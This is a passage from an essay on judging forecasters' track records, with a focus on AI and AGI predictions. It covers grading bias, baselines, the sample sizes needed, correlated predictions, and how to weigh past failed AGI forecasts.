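The remedy is to choose which forecasts to score before looking at the results. Mullins tried to take every usable forecast from each document. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* praises Tetlock and colleagues for assessing predictions systematically instead of picking a particularly good or bad one. Forecasters can also do this with their own predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) reviewed predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space, with dates attached, that he had published a year earlier. He plans to repeat the review every year until 2050. He grades himself, but he has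 left the original post unedited so anyone can check his marks against it.

### Difficulty and baselines

The economist Bryan Caplan has a 100% record in Luu's survey. Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's bad predictions and makes very conservative ones himself. This is a sensible way to win bets, but his record doesn't show that he would do well on harder questions.

The percentage of predictions that come true can even rank the worse of two forecasters higher. Suppose that Clara makes 90 easy predictions and ten hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. David makes ten easy predictions and 90 hard ones, and gets 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. David is better at both kinds, but his overall score is about 46% and Clara's is about 88%.

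Arb dealt with this by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for a prescient guess with no trend to support it. But the raters knew what had happened, and many things look obvious afterwards. Arb also lowered its difficulty rating for one of Asimov's best predictions to 3 between Karnofsky's draft and his final version, and Karnofsky disagreed. It is safer to have everyone answer the same questions, as forecasting tournaments do.

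Even a fair list of hard predictions means little without a baseline. In a small study of mental health care, experts predicted in 1981 that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, which Kott and Perconti cite as 72% accuracy. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the result is only moderately strong evidence of skill, and it is no evidence of skill if it was obvious in 1981 how most of the 18 would turn out.

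Mullins calculated that someone who picked a date at random within the next 36 years, for an event that could happen at any time within 59 years, would meet the 30% rule 21% of the time. Forecasts that extended measured trends did clearly better, succeeding 49% of the time, but experts' opinions succeeded only 17% of the time. Mullins still concludes that all the methods beat guessing, because the statistical test did not show any of them to be worse. That doesn't follow, because a method that is not clearly worse than guessing may still be no better.

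Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the web version of Muehlhauser's review, also finds this random-guess baseline unconvincing. The baseline depends heavily on the choice of 36 and 59 years, and Fye and colleagues concluded from a similar baseline that long-range forecasts did worse than guessing.

A trend line drawn at the time of the forecast is a more useful comparison. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Crowd Performance Analysis*, forecasters saw a projection from past data and could adjust it. Their forecasts seemed somewhat more accurate than the projection alone, although the sample was small. For Kurzweil, a fair baseline would be what an ordinary engineer in 1999 would have expected of computers in 2009.

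### Lenient and strict grading

Besides a grading rule fixed in advance, the best protection against lenient grading is to use several graders who don't know who made the forecast. They should also report full and partial successes separately. Readers can then see that Kurzweil's 86% success rate, by his own count, combines 78% full successes with 8% partial ones, and decide how much credit the partial successes deserve.

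Strict grading can also distort a track record. The AI Forecast Ledger quotes Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but marks it wrong because the number of radiologists grew. That growth tests only his separate forecast about jobs. The ledger uses two language models to check its verdicts, and their checks supported this one, but checking helps little if the grading rule tests the wrong claim.

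### How many predictions make a record

Suppose that a forecaster claims to be right 80% of the time, and a critic thinks the true figure is 60%. They want a test that wrongly rejects a true 80% only 5% of the time and catches a true 60% in 80% of cases. The usual formula for the number of independent predictions they need is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6,

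or 29. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, they would reject the claim if the forecaster got 19 or fewer of the 29 right. Someone who is really right 80% of the time does that badly in about 5% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time in about 79%.

The number of predictions needed rises quickly as the two accuracy rates get closer. It takes about 13 to tell 80% from 50%, but 109 to tell 80% from 70%. Few people have made even 29 clear predictions about AI that have come due.

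These figures assume that each prediction succeeds or fails independently, which is seldom true of a futurist's predictions. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation *r*, then *n* predictions carry only as much information about the hit rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 100 predictions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about five. If the true hit rate is 60%, the typical error in the observed rate is then about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 independent predictions.

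More predictions of the same kind hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.2 even a million are equivalent to fewer than five independent predictions. A record can be equivalent to 29 independent predictions only if the correlation is below about 0.034.

Kurzweil's predictions are probably linked in this way. Fisher and Severini describe the argument behind them as the idea that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over and grows even faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. His forecasts about computers, medicine and economic growth should therefore tend to come true or fail together, depending on whether this argument is right. His 147 predictions might carry only as much information as a handful of independent ones, which would weaken both his claim of 86% and Luu's 7%.

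The retrospective studies have the same problem. Mullins' poor result for expert opinion rests on 61 forecasts, all but one or two of which came from RAND's 1964 exercise. If that group was unusually optimistic or badly chosen, the result is very weak evidence about experts in general. Kott and Perconti similarly recommend combining several forecasters so that one exceptional person doesn't skew the results. It also helps to group predictions that depend on the same assumption and count each group as roughly one prediction.

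### From familiar events to unprecedented ones

Even a long, independent and fairly graded record may not show how well someone forecasts a different subject. In Tetlock's study, specialists had an advantage on questions about nuclear weapons but not on questions about borders. AGI differs far more from any subject on which people have a record than borders do from nuclear weapons. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with participants' views about the risks of the coming century.

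Tetlock's questions also had useful precedents. A forecaster asked in 1988 whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons could count how many countries had done so since 1945. Forecasts of machines that match humans, or of a colony on another planet growing to a million people, have no such precedents.

The best available remedy is to judge forecasters on events similar to the one they are predicting. For AGI, forecasts of when a machine would first do something, such as beating the chess champion, are more relevant than forecasts of chip prices. For a city on Mars, Musk's missed dates for landings are more relevant than his success at selling satellite internet. The reader can then give the record less weight, since the forecaster's skill may not carry over. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and a reader would otherwise have said 10%. If the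 reader thinks there is an even chance that the forecaster's skill carries over, 25% is a reasonable compromise.

### Should earlier failures count against new forecasts?

The case for discounting new forecasts of AGI is strong. Good, Simon and Minsky were among the most capable people in or near the field, and all three expected success far too early. Simon and Minsky had also just seen machines do impressive new things, as people have in the 2020s. Anyone who ignored the arguments and bet that AGI would not arrive within twenty years would have won every bet that came due in the twentieth century.

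But only failures come before a first success. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that building a flying machine might take one to ten million years. The record supported that view, since every earlier attempt had failed, but the Wright brothers flew that December. Until then, the list of failed forecasts looked the same as it would have if flight were impossible. Likewise, the failures of the 1980s are about equally likely whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2135, so they don't help much in choosing between those dates.

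The number of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* attempts as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 failed AGI forecasts and no successes, this gives the next one a chance of 1/22, or about 5%. But if all 20 had said "by 2000", they would all have failed for the same reason, that there was no AGI in 2000. Counting them as three independent failures gives 1/5, or 20%. The rule is crude because it ignores each forecast's time horizon and everything that has changed since, but it shows how much the discount for past failures depends on whether they were independent.

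Fisher and Severini distinguish between "strong" and "weak" believers in transformative AI. Strong believers, such as Kurzweil, treat the transformation as inevitable. Weak believers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Repeated failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a date, but a much weaker reason to reject someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, since that person already thinks there is a 70% chance it won't arrive by then.

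Old records can also help correct a date, though not by a simple rule. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he had said. If the same held for someone who now expects AGI in five years, it would arrive in twenty, but one forecast is a poor basis for a multiplier. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which suggests that no correction is needed. However, Mullins could measure the error only for events with a known date, which left out 187 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. These included forecasts of events that still hadn't happened, which are the most over-optimistic kind.

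Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods that extended measured trends were best at predicting when. A reader could therefore take experts' belief that AGI is possible more seriously than their dates, and allow for a much wider range of years than they give. The same approach suits Musk's forecasts for Mars. The dates he missed were all too early, which is a good reason to expect his next one to slip as well.
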